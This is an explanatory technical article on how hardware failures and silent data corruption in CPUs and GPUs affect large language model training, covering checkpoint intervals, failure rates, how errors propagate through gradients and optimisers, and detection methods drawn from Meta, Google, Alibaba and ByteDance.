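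Llama 3's 3.1 hours between stops is longer than the 1.8 hours that Kokolis and colleagues projected for a job of the same size, and six times as long as their measured rate would imply. They also calculated that, even with the failure rate of the more reliable cluster, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have to save about every two minutes and restart in about two minutes to spend 90% of its time on useful work. Restarts on the research clusters took between 5 and 20 minutes.

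### Whether failures will limit the size of training runs

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the scale of AI training, at least in the near or medium term. Its argument begins with Llama 3, whose state came to 4.86 terabytes at 12 bytes per weight. Meta's storage could save that in about 2.5 seconds at 2 terabytes a second. For a save that short, the square-root formula gives an interval of four minutes between saves and a loss of 2.1% of training time.

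It then calculates that about 70 million GPUs could train the same model before a save took as long as the average time between failures. If each GPU instead copied its 4 gigabytes to the memory of four others, over links that carry 50 gigabytes a second, a save would take 0.32 seconds and the limit would rise to about 560 million GPUs.

In practice, a company with that many GPUs would train a larger model. Epoch AI assumes it would follow the Chinchilla rule, under which the best number of weights grows with the square root of computing power. The state to save would then grow more slowly than the cluster. Even if the network's total capacity also grew only with the square root of the number of GPUs, the limit would be 94 billion GPUs.

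A job would become inefficient at a size far below these limits. When a save takes as long as the time between failures, Daly's formula gives a loss of 84%, even if restarts are instant. To keep the loss from saving and repeated work to 10%, the time between failures must be about 200 times the length of a save. For the Llama 3 model, that allows about 360,000 GPUs with a 2.5-second save and 2.8 million with a 0.32-second save. At the failure rate Kokolis and colleagues measured on 1,024 GPUs, the 2.8 million would fall to about 450,000. The conclusion still holds for today's clusters if the copies go to GPU memory, but the margin is much smaller than these limits imply.

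The 2.1% doesn't include restart time, which matters more as clusters grow. Epoch AI estimates that reading the state back from storage took Llama 3 about five minutes, because all 128 replicas had to load it through the same connection. Over 419 interruptions, this adds up to 2.7% of the run. The total loss is then about 5%, which fits Meta's figure of more than 90% useful time. A cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes on average, so a five-minute reload would finish before the next failure less than one time in five. To keep the loss from restarts below 10%, the cluster would have to detect each failure and resume work in less than about 19 seconds.

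The argument therefore works only if the failure rate stays steady, spare machines are ready at once, the surviving machines hold the training state in memory, and software can find the fault and reconnect everything within seconds. Epoch AI acknowledges that a lot of engineering remains, and that only Google had demonstrated recovery from GPU memory in large training runs at the time.

### A comparison of recovery methods on the same hardware

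In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) compared eight recovery methods under the same conditions, which lets us test some of these assumptions. They trained small models on eight V100 GPUs in two servers, divided the work among the GPUs in several ways, and killed one or more worker processes during training.

When one worker died and no recovery method was active, six of the eight configurations stopped for good. These included ordinary data parallelism, pipeline parallelism, tensor parallelism and a combination of all three. The surviving workers took about 600 seconds to detect the failure, because that is the default time limit in PyTorch, the training software. Lowering the limit to 30 seconds cut detection time to 30 seconds, but even that is too slow for a job on a million GPUs. A very short limit would also risk treating slow machines as dead ones.

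Copying to memory was less useful than Epoch AI's calculation suggests. With ordinary data parallelism and about 205 megabytes of state per GPU, saving to disk slowed training by 0.5%, while copying to another worker's memory slowed it by 3.8%. One GPU could write the disk checkpoint while the other seven kept training, but all eight had to take part in the memory copy. Restoring the state took about 17 milliseconds from memory and 155 from disk. Aljbab and Barrak calculate that the faster recovery would make up for the extra slowdown only if failures came every few seconds.

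Copying 2.5 to 2.7 gigabytes per GPU to memory slowed training by 14% to 176%, depending on how the work was divided. The worst slowdowns came partly from saving far too often. The job saved every 100 steps, which in those configurations took only about 3.3 seconds, while each save took more than 5. The copying speed is more informative than the slowdown, and it was roughly half a gigabyte a second, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI assumes. Large clusters should do better, because the test used older hardware and a slower software path, but having fast links doesn't guarantee that copying will be fast.

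The researchers also killed two workers at once, or three at intervals of 30 seconds, and only one configuration recovered reliably. In the others, a usable copy of the state often survived, but the test software could not regroup the remaining workers in time. Epoch AI calculates the chance of a much rarer event, the loss of every copy of the state. Meta's record with Llama 3 shows that production software can regroup thousands of GPUs, so this result suggests a problem that engineers must solve at each new scale rather than a fixed limit.

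The configuration that survived several crashes uses gossip training, in which each worker keeps its own version of the model and averages its weights with those of its neighbours. When one worker died, its neighbours dropped it within about half a second and continued. The group then processed 18% more examples a second, because the neighbours had fewer partners to wait for, but it learned no faster. A second design, which used a central server, also kept going after a single crash. The server waited up to five seconds for gradients, then continued without the missing worker, and training slowed by about a seventh because one of the seven workers was gone. Gossip training avoids the restart by allowing workers to hold slightly different weights.

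Aljbab and Barrak used eight GPUs, so their results cannot show how long recovery would take on 100,000, and most of their recovery times were calculated, not measured. They observed training continue or recover in only 10 of 133 workable combinations of design, method and failure pattern. In a separate measurement, loading saved state took 20% to 120% longer than calculated. Their finding about which designs stop when a worker disappears is the most likely to apply to large clusters, because it depends on which processes wait for others.

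All the failures in these tests were crashes. A GPU that keeps running but returns wrong numbers triggers no timeout, and the job saves its errors in the next checkpoint. Young's formula assumes that failures are noticed immediately. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) shows that when detection is very slow, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the detection delay. If an error goes unnoticed for a day, a job that keeps only its last few hours of checkpoints has no clean checkpoint to restore.

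## Processors that give wrong answers without any error signal

Some processors pass every factory test and run normally for months, yet get certain calculations wrong. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) describes this problem at Google. A core is one of the units in a processor that execute instructions, and the paper calls a core that miscalculates "mercurial".

Google discovered the problem when a harmless code change made its servers use certain instructions more often and a small number of machines began producing wrong results, according to *#18 Cores that don't count*, a reader's summary of the paper (kevins981, 2021). The defects probably existed before the change, but the old code rarely exposed them.

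In the same year, Meta reported that one machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero. Zero is a valid file size, so nothing crashed, and a database lost files. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recounts that case and adds several from Alibaba's cloud. In one, a storage program kept reporting that customers' data didn't match its checksum. After weeks of debugging, engineers found a processor that sometimes miscalculated the checksum.

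These errors do the most damage when other data depends on the result. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, traced a batch of undecryptable encryption keys to one instruction that sometimes gave wrong answers on one cloud machine. Encrypted data is unreadable without its key, even if the data itself is stored perfectly, but Rubrik recovered everything.

### How common faulty processors are

Wang and colleagues made the first large systematic count of these processors. Over 32 months, Alibaba tested more than a million processors in 28 datacentres and found 361 faulty ones per million. The chips' manufacturer supplied the 633 test programs and confirmed the faulty processors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer figure of about 1,000 per million for Google, covering AI accelerators as well as ordinary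 processors.

| Fleet | What the operator counted | Main method | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Faulty cores, per machine | Tracing disruption to particular cores | Roughly 1,000 |
| Meta, 2021 | Faulty processors, per machine | A large library of tests | Roughly 1,000 |
| Alibaba, 2023 | Faulty processors, per processor | Tests before and during service | 361 |
| Google, 2025 | Faulty chips of all types, per chip | Tests, crash records and checks in software | About 1,000 |

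These rates aren't directly comparable. A machine can hold several processors and a processor can hold dozens of cores, so the same defects give a different rate in each unit. Google and Meta published only orders of magnitude in 2021. The rate also depends heavily on which chips a fleet uses. Alibaba's ranged from 8 to 929 per million across nine chip designs, and Google's from 318 to 1,857 across 11 platforms. Better tests find more defective chips, which raises a fleet's measured rate. Mitra and colleagues call their own figures a lower bound for this reason.

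Separate figures for accelerators are scarce. Meta's figure is about one faulty device per thousand, according to a summary by ZenML, a machine-learning software company. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters but doesn't give the total number of GPUs in those clusters, so it provides no failure rate.

If one accelerator in a thousand is defective, a job on 100,000 would include about 100 that sometimes miscalculate. Google measured how often defective accelerators do this by adding checks to thousands of training jobs. The median defective accelerator produced one wrong output per 1,090 hours of checked running time, or about one every 45 days. A hundred such chips would together produce one roughly every 11 hours.

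The same arithmetic for Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs gives about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days, while Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption. The two figures agree reasonably well for such a rough method. Some gap is expected, because the one-per-thousand rate covers a chip's whole life, operators remove the bad chips they find, and many wrong outputs never stop a job.

### Why a faulty chip is usually right

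Most of these faults appear to be manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have such a defect, at least ten times the industry's target, and that a fifth of those corrupt data silently. Some defects cause errors from the start, while others are weak spots that fail within weeks or months of use. Chips also wear out. *LLM-PRISM* lists several ageing processes, including electromigration, in which the current gradually displaces metal atoms in a wire. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but it does no lasting damage, whereas the chips in these studies repeat their errors.

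Researchers disagree about how much ageing matters. Mitra and colleagues blame early defects because they usually see failures long before the end of a chip's expected life. Zheng and colleagues blame wear because only a quarter of their 23 GPUs failed in tests before installation, and 40% first showed errors after about a year. But that 40% is only nine GPUs, and a defect that only certain calculations expose could go unnoticed for a year without getting worse. Their better evidence is that a GPU's error rate typically rose once errors had begun.

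A permanent defect, whatever its origin, may cause errors only some of the time. If a defect fixes one wire in an adding circuit at 0, every sum that needs a 0 on that wire still comes out right, so the error depends on the data. Other defects slow a signal down. A chip reads its circuits at each tick of a clock, and if a signal arrives after the tick, the chip reads the wrong value. Voltage, temperature and clock speed all affect whether the signal arrives in time.

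In six of the 27 Alibaba processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely, the error rate grew exponentially with temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, well within its normal range, and days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another had a bad core that failed only when the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling.

Whether a faulty processor makes an error can also depend on the instructions it ran earlier, because they change the chip's internal state. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (*ITHICA*, 2026) tested more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be faulty, and detected errors on 100. Among the servers they analysed in detail, only one failed when a test repeated a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences, sometimes whole programs.

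Vavelidou and colleagues found that heavy use of a defective instruction was a poor predictor of errors. This conflicts with part of the Alibaba study by Wang and colleagues, which reported that errors appear when a program uses the defective instruction very heavily. Vavelidou and colleagues have stronger evidence because they checked individual instructions inside long programs, while Wang and colleagues often had to infer the bad instruction from how often each test used it. Overall load may still matter, because errors became more frequent when Wang and colleagues made a processor busier while holding its temperature nearly constant.

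### What errors a faulty GPU makes

Faulty GPUs are rare and hard to study, so Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA and Duke University simulated them in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They modelled two of a datacentre GPU's main processing blocks down to the individual logic gates, and ran 63 small programs on the model, mostly additions and multiplications of numbers or matrices. In each run they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, then compared the output with that of a fault-free run.

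The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours. About 28,000 of them ended in a hang or a detected error, and about 25,000 in silent corruption. Together, the silent cases contained 600 million wrong values:

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the right number | 50.68% |
| Ordinary number with one or more bits flipped | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

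Training software often checks for infinities and for "not a number", the code a chip returns for an undefined result such as 0 ÷ 0. By this count, that check would miss 99% of the wrong values.

The location of the fault affected the type of error. Faults in the control circuits, which schedule the work, often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing block's output, and the corrupted values were mostly zeros. Faults in the arithmetic circuits corrupted fewer values. Bit flips were more common in a number's low-order digits than in its exponent, which sets its scale. Single-bit flips made up at most 40% of the ordinary bit-flip errors for any part of the chip, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 72% to 98% on ordinary processors.

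The errors also clustered. A GPU runs its threads (parallel streams of instructions) in groups of 32 that perform the same operation together. Several threads can share one faulty circuit, so wrong values recurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every fourth, eighth or sixteenth position. *LLM-PRISM*, which shares several authors with this study, found similar structure in simulated faults in NVIDIA's H100. One fault in a matrix unit corrupted three-by-three patches of the output, and one in a cache corrupted an entire row.

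Many earlier studies tested how well AI models tolerate hardware faults by flipping one random bit in one number. The silent cases in the simulation had an average of 24,000 wrong values each, so a single flip greatly understates how many values are wrong. But it can also overstate how far a value is off. A random flip in a 32-bit number hits the exponent a quarter of the time and can change the value enormously, while the simulated faults seldom caused such large changes. The earlier results could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether a model copes better with one huge error or with thousands of zeros and small errors.

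The exact shares also call for some caution. Tung and colleagues counted wrong values, so a control fault that wiped out a whole output counted far more than an arithmetic fault that altered a few numbers. Many of the zeros appeared because the output memory started at zero and the faulty chip never wrote to it. In a real job, the same fault might leave old data in place. The simulation also left out defects that only slow a signal down, though Tung and colleagues argue that the resulting errors would spread through the same circuits and look similar.

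### Tests before and during service

A factory can spend only a few minutes testing each chip, while operators can run tests for hours. Alibaba tests its processors on delivery, at the datacentre and when it installs their working software. These three rounds caught 90% of the faulty processors it identified. On one large Google platform, a few days of tests before service caught only 12% of defective machines. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's includes chips that merely crash and Alibaba's leaves out faulty chips that its tests never caught. Mitra and colleagues have several times seen detections tail off, as if the tests had found nearly every bad chip, and then found many more with further tests.

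Testing has to continue after processors enter service, when it takes machine time from paid work. Meta (2022) runs short tests alongside normal work and longer ones while machines are out of production. According to The Cyber Post, the short tests found 70% of known corruptions within 15 days, while the long ones took six months but also found cases the short ones missed.

Alibaba's standard round of tests takes 10.55 hours per processor every three months, about 0.5% of the processor's time. In one part of the fleet, 560 of the 633 test programs had never found a fault. Wang and colleagues gave more time to the other 73 and slowed down processors that ran unusually hot. Their method cut the round to 1.02 hours and found more of the known errors, though they evaluated it on processors whose faults they had already studied.

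Standard tests do worse on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that these tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's faulty GPUs because they didn't reproduce the data and sequence of operations in real training. Recording more of the calculation can also hide a fault. When the researchers did this on two faulty GPUs, the error rate fell, probably because the recording changed the timing.

Google finds many bad chips through ordinary signs of trouble, such as crashes, which identified 49% of the defective machines on the platform above, more than any set of tests. One rule flags a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes in a month, provided there are at least five crashes and they occur in at least three different parts of the code. A software bug would tend to crash the same part of the code repeatedly, on any core. More than 70% of the cores flagged by this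 rule turned out to corrupt data silently, but the rule can't find a chip that never causes a crash.

### Doing the work twice

The most direct protection is to run every calculation twice and compare the results. This doubles the computation, and a mismatch doesn't show which result is right. Running each calculation three times allows a majority vote but triples the computation. For one computation on 100,000 GPUs, full duplication would use half the GPUs for repeat calculations to guard against about 100 bad chips.

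Vavelidou and colleagues showed that repeating a calculation on the same chip usually reveals a defect, even though the defect is present both times. They modified a set of Google's test programs to repeat individual instructions and compare the answers, and detected 89 faulty servers, against 64 for the programs' original checks. Tests that they built in the same way from common datacentre workloads found 11 more. In 24% of the mismatches, both answers were wrong, but in different ways. The method misses a defect that gives the same wrong answer each time, which may explain some of the six servers that only the original checks caught.

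Because bad chips repeat their errors, Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the work. This takes much less computation than checking all of it, but errors get through until a check catches one. If an operator checks 1% of the running time, the median defective accelerator in Google's data would go about 12 years between detected errors. Sampling at that level would quickly find only the chips that fail far more often than the median.

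### Checksums inside matrix multiplication

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and this operation can be checked with much less computation. Suppose a chip multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The column and row sums of the product can be computed without the product itself. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these by B gives the product's column sums, 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the product's row sums are 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93.

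| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | |

If a flipped bit turns the 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the second row to 97 instead of 93. The wrong entry must be where that column and row cross, and it must be 4 too high, so the software can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

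Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, and the two checks add 2*n*². The checks double the number of multiplications in this tiny example, but add only 0.05% for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. They also require some extra additions.

This method misses some errors. Computers round most numbers that aren't integers, so the sums never match exactly and the software has to allow a small difference. An error smaller than that allowance passes, and one of ByteDance's faulty GPUs made errors of less than a thousandth. If a control fault stops the chip from writing both the product and the expected sums, they may all stay at zero and pass the check because they match. The checks also cover only multiplication. The first error appeared in a plain matrix multiplication on just four of the 23 ByteDance GPUs. On the others, it appeared in operations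 such as attention, which includes matrix multiplication among other steps, or in the code that rescales and moves numbers.

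## Silent data corruption while a language model is trained

In a training job, a wrong number rarely stays on the chip that produced it. Within one step, it can spread to every replica and leave them all with the same incorrect weights.

### From one wrong product to every replica

Each training step has two passes. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights and sends the result to the next layer, until the model predicts the next token. The loss measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer back to the first and compute a gradient for each weight.

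If a chip multiplies wrongly in the forward pass, the next layer uses the wrong product as an ordinary input, and the error carries into the loss and the gradients. An error in the backward pass enters the gradients directly. The replica that includes the faulty chip then sends its gradients to the other replicas for averaging, without anything to mark the bad ones.

The effect of averaging on an error depends on the error's size. Chips often hold gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Suppose a job has 128 replicas, as Llama 3's did, and the correct gradient for one weight is 0.000001 on each of them. The table shows what happens if one bit flips on one replica.

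| Flipped bit | Gradient on the faulty replica | Average over 128 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | Off by less than 1% | Off by less than 0.01% |
| A middle exponent bit | 65,536 times too large | 513 times too large |
| Highest exponent bit | About 3 × 10³² | About 3 × 10³⁰ |

Averaging divides each error by 128. This makes the small error negligible, but the large ones still outweigh the 127 correct values, and every replica applies the resulting average.

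Engineers at the AI company Adept recommended checking that all replicas hold identical weights. As Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, this misses any error that happened before the averaging. The averaging spreads such an error to every replica, so their weights still match. The check can catch a replica that miscalculates its new weights after the averaging. But in many jobs each GPU updates only a share of the weights and sends the results to the rest, which spreads that kind of error too.

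### Why the damage outlasts the error

Most training software clips very large gradients. It computes the norm of the whole gradient (the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries) and compares it with a limit, usually 1. If the norm *G* is above 1, the software multiplies every entry by 1/*G*. If one entry is wrong and enormous, the clipped gradient consists almost entirely of that entry, and the correct entries shrink to nearly zero. If the norm is too large for the computer to represent, it becomes infinity, so 1/*G* and every clipped entry become zero, and the whole cluster's work for that step is lost. The error in the last row of the table would cause this, because the square of 3 × 10³⁰ exceeds the range of a 32-bit number.

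Clipping also leaves the wrong entry far too large for a single weight. In a model with a billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, a typical entry is about 1/√10⁹, or 0.00003. If clipping cuts the wrong entry to 1, it is still about 30,000 times as large as a typical entry.

The clipped gradient goes to the optimiser, the part of the software that changes the weights. A common choice is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small terms, it does the following with each new gradient *g*:

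- *m* becomes β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
- *v* becomes β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²
- the weight changes by −η*m*/√*v*

Here *m* tracks the recent direction of the gradient, *v* tracks its recent size, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. Suppose a weight's gradient normally has a size of 1 and varies in sign, so that *v* is about 1 and *m* is near 0. Then a single wrong gradient of 30,000 arrives. With β₁ at its usual 0.9, the effect depends on β₂:

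| | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong change to the weight | 0.45η | 3.2η |
| Total wrong change as *m* fades | 5.8η | 32η |
| Steps until the weight learns at 70% of its normal speed | About 340 | About 13,700 |

The first change to the weight is small because the error raises *v* as well as *m*, and it can't exceed (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, however large the error. But *m* keeps pushing the weight the wrong way for dozens of steps, and the weight then barely changes for much longer because *v* is still inflated. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient sent *v* to infinity and training stalled completely.

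A checkpoint stores *m* and *v* along with the weights, so restarting from a checkpoint saved after the error restores all of the damage. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defective GPU visibly affects the loss only once in 10,000 steps, the job will have saved at least ten bad checkpoints before anyone notices.

### What companies have recorded

Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. It interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training job six times in 54 days, or once every nine days on average.

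Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from numerical errors, 5.5% of the total. This category includes both training that stopped on "not a number" (NaN) values and corruption that engineers found by evaluating the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers. Automated tools handled most other failures, but numerical errors often needed manual investigation, which took several hours to several days.

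The 32 neighbouring weights that jumped by more than 10 million all belonged to one expert, a block that a layer uses for only some tokens. If Meta used AdamW or a similar optimizer, a bad gradient could have moved a weight by only a few times the learning rate, which is far below 1. The error therefore probably happened when the new weights were calculated or stored. GPUs also run threads in groups of 32, which fits the number of weights affected.

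ByteDance has looked for errors that don't stop training. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added checks to the company's training software and ran them for 35 million GPU-hours. The checks found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss.

Most of the checks relied on calculations that the job already did twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. ByteDance's software keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and uses it to check the second, because the two results should match bit for bit. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. Together the checks slowed training by 0.86%.

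The table puts these records on a common scale. The figure for GPU-hours in Meta's larger job comes from its overall rate of interruptions.

| Job | What the company counted | Number | GPU-hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Interruptions | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions | 37 | 1.5 million |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Faulty servers | 7 | 8 million |
| ByteDance | Confirmed incidents | 18 | 1.9 million |
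| ByteDance | Incidents with a visible failure | 3 | 12 million |

At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. If five out of six incidents are also invisible at other companies, those that count only interruptions miss most incidents. The invisible share may be lower at a company without such checks, because ByteDance removes faulty GPUs once it finds them, and some of those GPUs would have caused visible failures later. ByteDance recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

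Errors from one faulty GPU can be visible even when thousands of healthy GPUs are training the same model. In a ByteDance job on about 10,000 GPUs, corruption caused sharp spikes in the gradient norm and the loss. The spikes disappeared after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

### Repeating the same training to find the culprit

A spike in the loss can also come from unusual data, a software bug or an unstable learning rate. After one spike, ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in at least six of them, but at different steps, and others ran normally. A software bug would usually have caused a spike at the same step each time, so engineers suspected the hardware.

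Repeating a calculation can confirm silent data corruption, but only if healthy machines give identical answers, and by default they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run.

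Meta's engineers therefore wrote a version of training that runs on a single server and always gives the same result:

1. They fix the data for every step.
2. They turn off some fast versions of attention and the automatic tuning that chooses between methods of calculation, and require the remaining software to use repeatable methods.
3. They train for a set number of steps, save a checkpoint and repeat the run.
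4. They compare the checkpoints. A server whose result differs from the others is suspect.

Because the test doesn't involve any other server, a difference can't come from a fault elsewhere. But the test can miss a rare error. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was defective, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, ten repeats would miss the defect 82% of the time. The GPU failed only when the numbers it multiplied fell within certain ranges, which a standard test might never use.

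ByteDance gets closer to the original conditions by replaying the job that failed. Zheng and colleagues split its replicas in half, give both halves the same data and compare fingerprints of the results that pass between groups of layers. This usually identifies the faulty group in fewer than 100 steps. The job can then resume without that group within an hour, while engineers look for the exact GPU. The method has found 40 defective GPUs. It requires the original job to use repeatable calculations from the start, but ByteDance found that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

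### Training on servers with real defects

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from natural errors by training models on servers that a cloud provider's automated checks had removed from production, and comparing the results with training on healthy servers. They examined the outputs of parts of the model, single optimiser steps and longer periods of training. The experiments involved 30 nodes and up to 4,500 steps, according to *LLM-PRISM*.

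Models trained from scratch on the faulty servers ended up with different weights, even where the loss looked normal. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, sometimes produced spikes in the loss. Checksums on matrix multiplication caught few of the errors, which suggests that many of the faults were in other parts of the chips.

Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), three researchers at Amazon Web Services, followed this with a more systematic comparison in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*. They trained the same model on 12 faulty servers, one server at a time. The model had 24 layers and, by the usual rule of thumb, about 1.5 billion weights. Their software made every calculation repeatable, so any difference from a healthy server's results came from corruption. Most runs lasted 5,000 steps.

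| Learning rate | β₂ | Starting point | Final loss on the worst faulty server | Servers more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | Scratch | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | Scratch | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Scratch | Training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | Scratch | 3.08% higher | 6 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Healthy checkpoint, step 2,000 | 0.05% higher | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.99 | Healthy checkpoint, step 3,000 | 1.21% higher | 5 |

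Corruption did little harm when training was stable and much more when it wasn't. The highest learning rate gave the lowest loss on a healthy server, but it was also the only one at which a faulty server made training diverge. Early training was also more fragile. With the same high learning rate, starting from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 nearly removed the harm. A high β₂ may add to the damage by giving the optimizer a longer memory, as in the AdamW example, though Pei and colleagues attribute the result to less stable training.

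One server made no errors on the standard model but eventually produced NaN values while training a larger one, with 12 much wider layers and roughly 5.4 billion weights. Skipping the affected steps didn't stop the run from diverging after 1,500 steps, because its gradients were already growing out of control. Limits on individual gradients prevented divergence in some of the smaller runs, but they couldn't prevent the NaN values, and tight limits worsened training on healthy servers.

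### Injecting faults on purpose

Real defects are hard to control, so other researchers corrupt calculations deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used a tool that flips chosen bits in a number just before a GPU multiplies it, then restores the number afterwards. They used one GPU and models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights.

Flipping the sign or fraction bits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping high exponent bits could raise the loss or produce NaN values. For one sensitive operation in the 60-million-weight model, more frequent faults did much more damage. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand, which was the same as the loss without faults.

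The researchers then tested a remedy. Their software measures how much the optimiser changes the weights in each step, and flags a step if

Δ*R* > μ / (α√Δ*G*)

where Δ*R* is the change in the size of the update since the previous step, μ is the average of that change early in training, Δ*G* is the rise in the gradient norm and α sets the sensitivity. When it flags a step, the software computes that step again. The final test lasted 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps in the most sensitive operations.

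| Final loss | 60 million weights | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with flagged steps recomputed | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

The faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Recomputing flagged steps removed almost all of this setback and slowed training by about 1%. But the researchers turned the fault off during each repeat, whereas a chip with a permanent defect could make the same error again.

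*LLM-PRISM* studies permanent defects. Its researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output from their simulated H100. They replayed these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which simulated a fault in 0.1% to 100% of steps.

Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so lower is again better. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference, while faults in 5% or more caused damage. Even with a fault in every step, the median perplexity in one 16-bit format was 28.58, close to the normal 28.54. But the worst 5% of those runs had perplexities above 192, even though they finished without crashing.

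The number format affected how training failed. In one format, 11% of the smaller model's runs finished with a changed perplexity and 17% crashed. In an 8-bit format, only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity, but 42% crashed. A crash wastes more machine time at once, but engineers can see that something is wrong.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors with the largest immediate effect also did the most lasting damage. They trained two models, with 124 million and 135 million weights, and in 1% of steps corrupted 100,000 values in one part of a layer on one GPU. They compared the largest rise in the loss during training with the rise that remained at the end.

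The most lasting damage in the forward pass came from errors in the queries and keys of attention, although these barely affected the loss at first. In attention, a layer scores a query from each token against keys from other tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to mix those tokens' information. If a score is wrong, the shares still add up to 1, so the output has a normal size but draws on the wrong tokens. Later updates build on that mistake. Errors in most other parts of the layer produced values of abnormal size and a larger jump in the loss, but later steps without errors gradually corrected them.

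Xia and colleagues designed a separate protection for each kind of error. Their software computes queries and keys twice, checks for values of abnormal size elsewhere, and multiplies gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass, then divides them by the same number. The multiplication changes which exponent bits are 1. In the earlier example, the gradient was 0.000001, and flipping its middle exponent bit made it 65,536 times too large. If the gradient is first multiplied by 2¹⁵, flipping the same bit makes it 65,536 times too small, which does much less harm to an average.

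The tests used models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged, while protected training finished with a loss within 0.001 of normal. The protection slowed training by 1.7% to 6.8%. The Berlin method also prevented divergence. But when each fault corrupted only ten values, it removed less than half of the final damage, probably because small errors don't cause the sudden large updates that it detects.

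### How much harm a typical error does

The experiments gave different results about which errors are worst. In the Berlin tests, forward-pass errors mostly faded, and backward-pass errors caused the lasting damage. In *LLM-PRISM*, forward-pass errors were among the most harmful, while training largely recovered from errors in the weight gradients because averaging and *m* smoothed them out. The injected errors followed different patterns in the two studies, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every defect.

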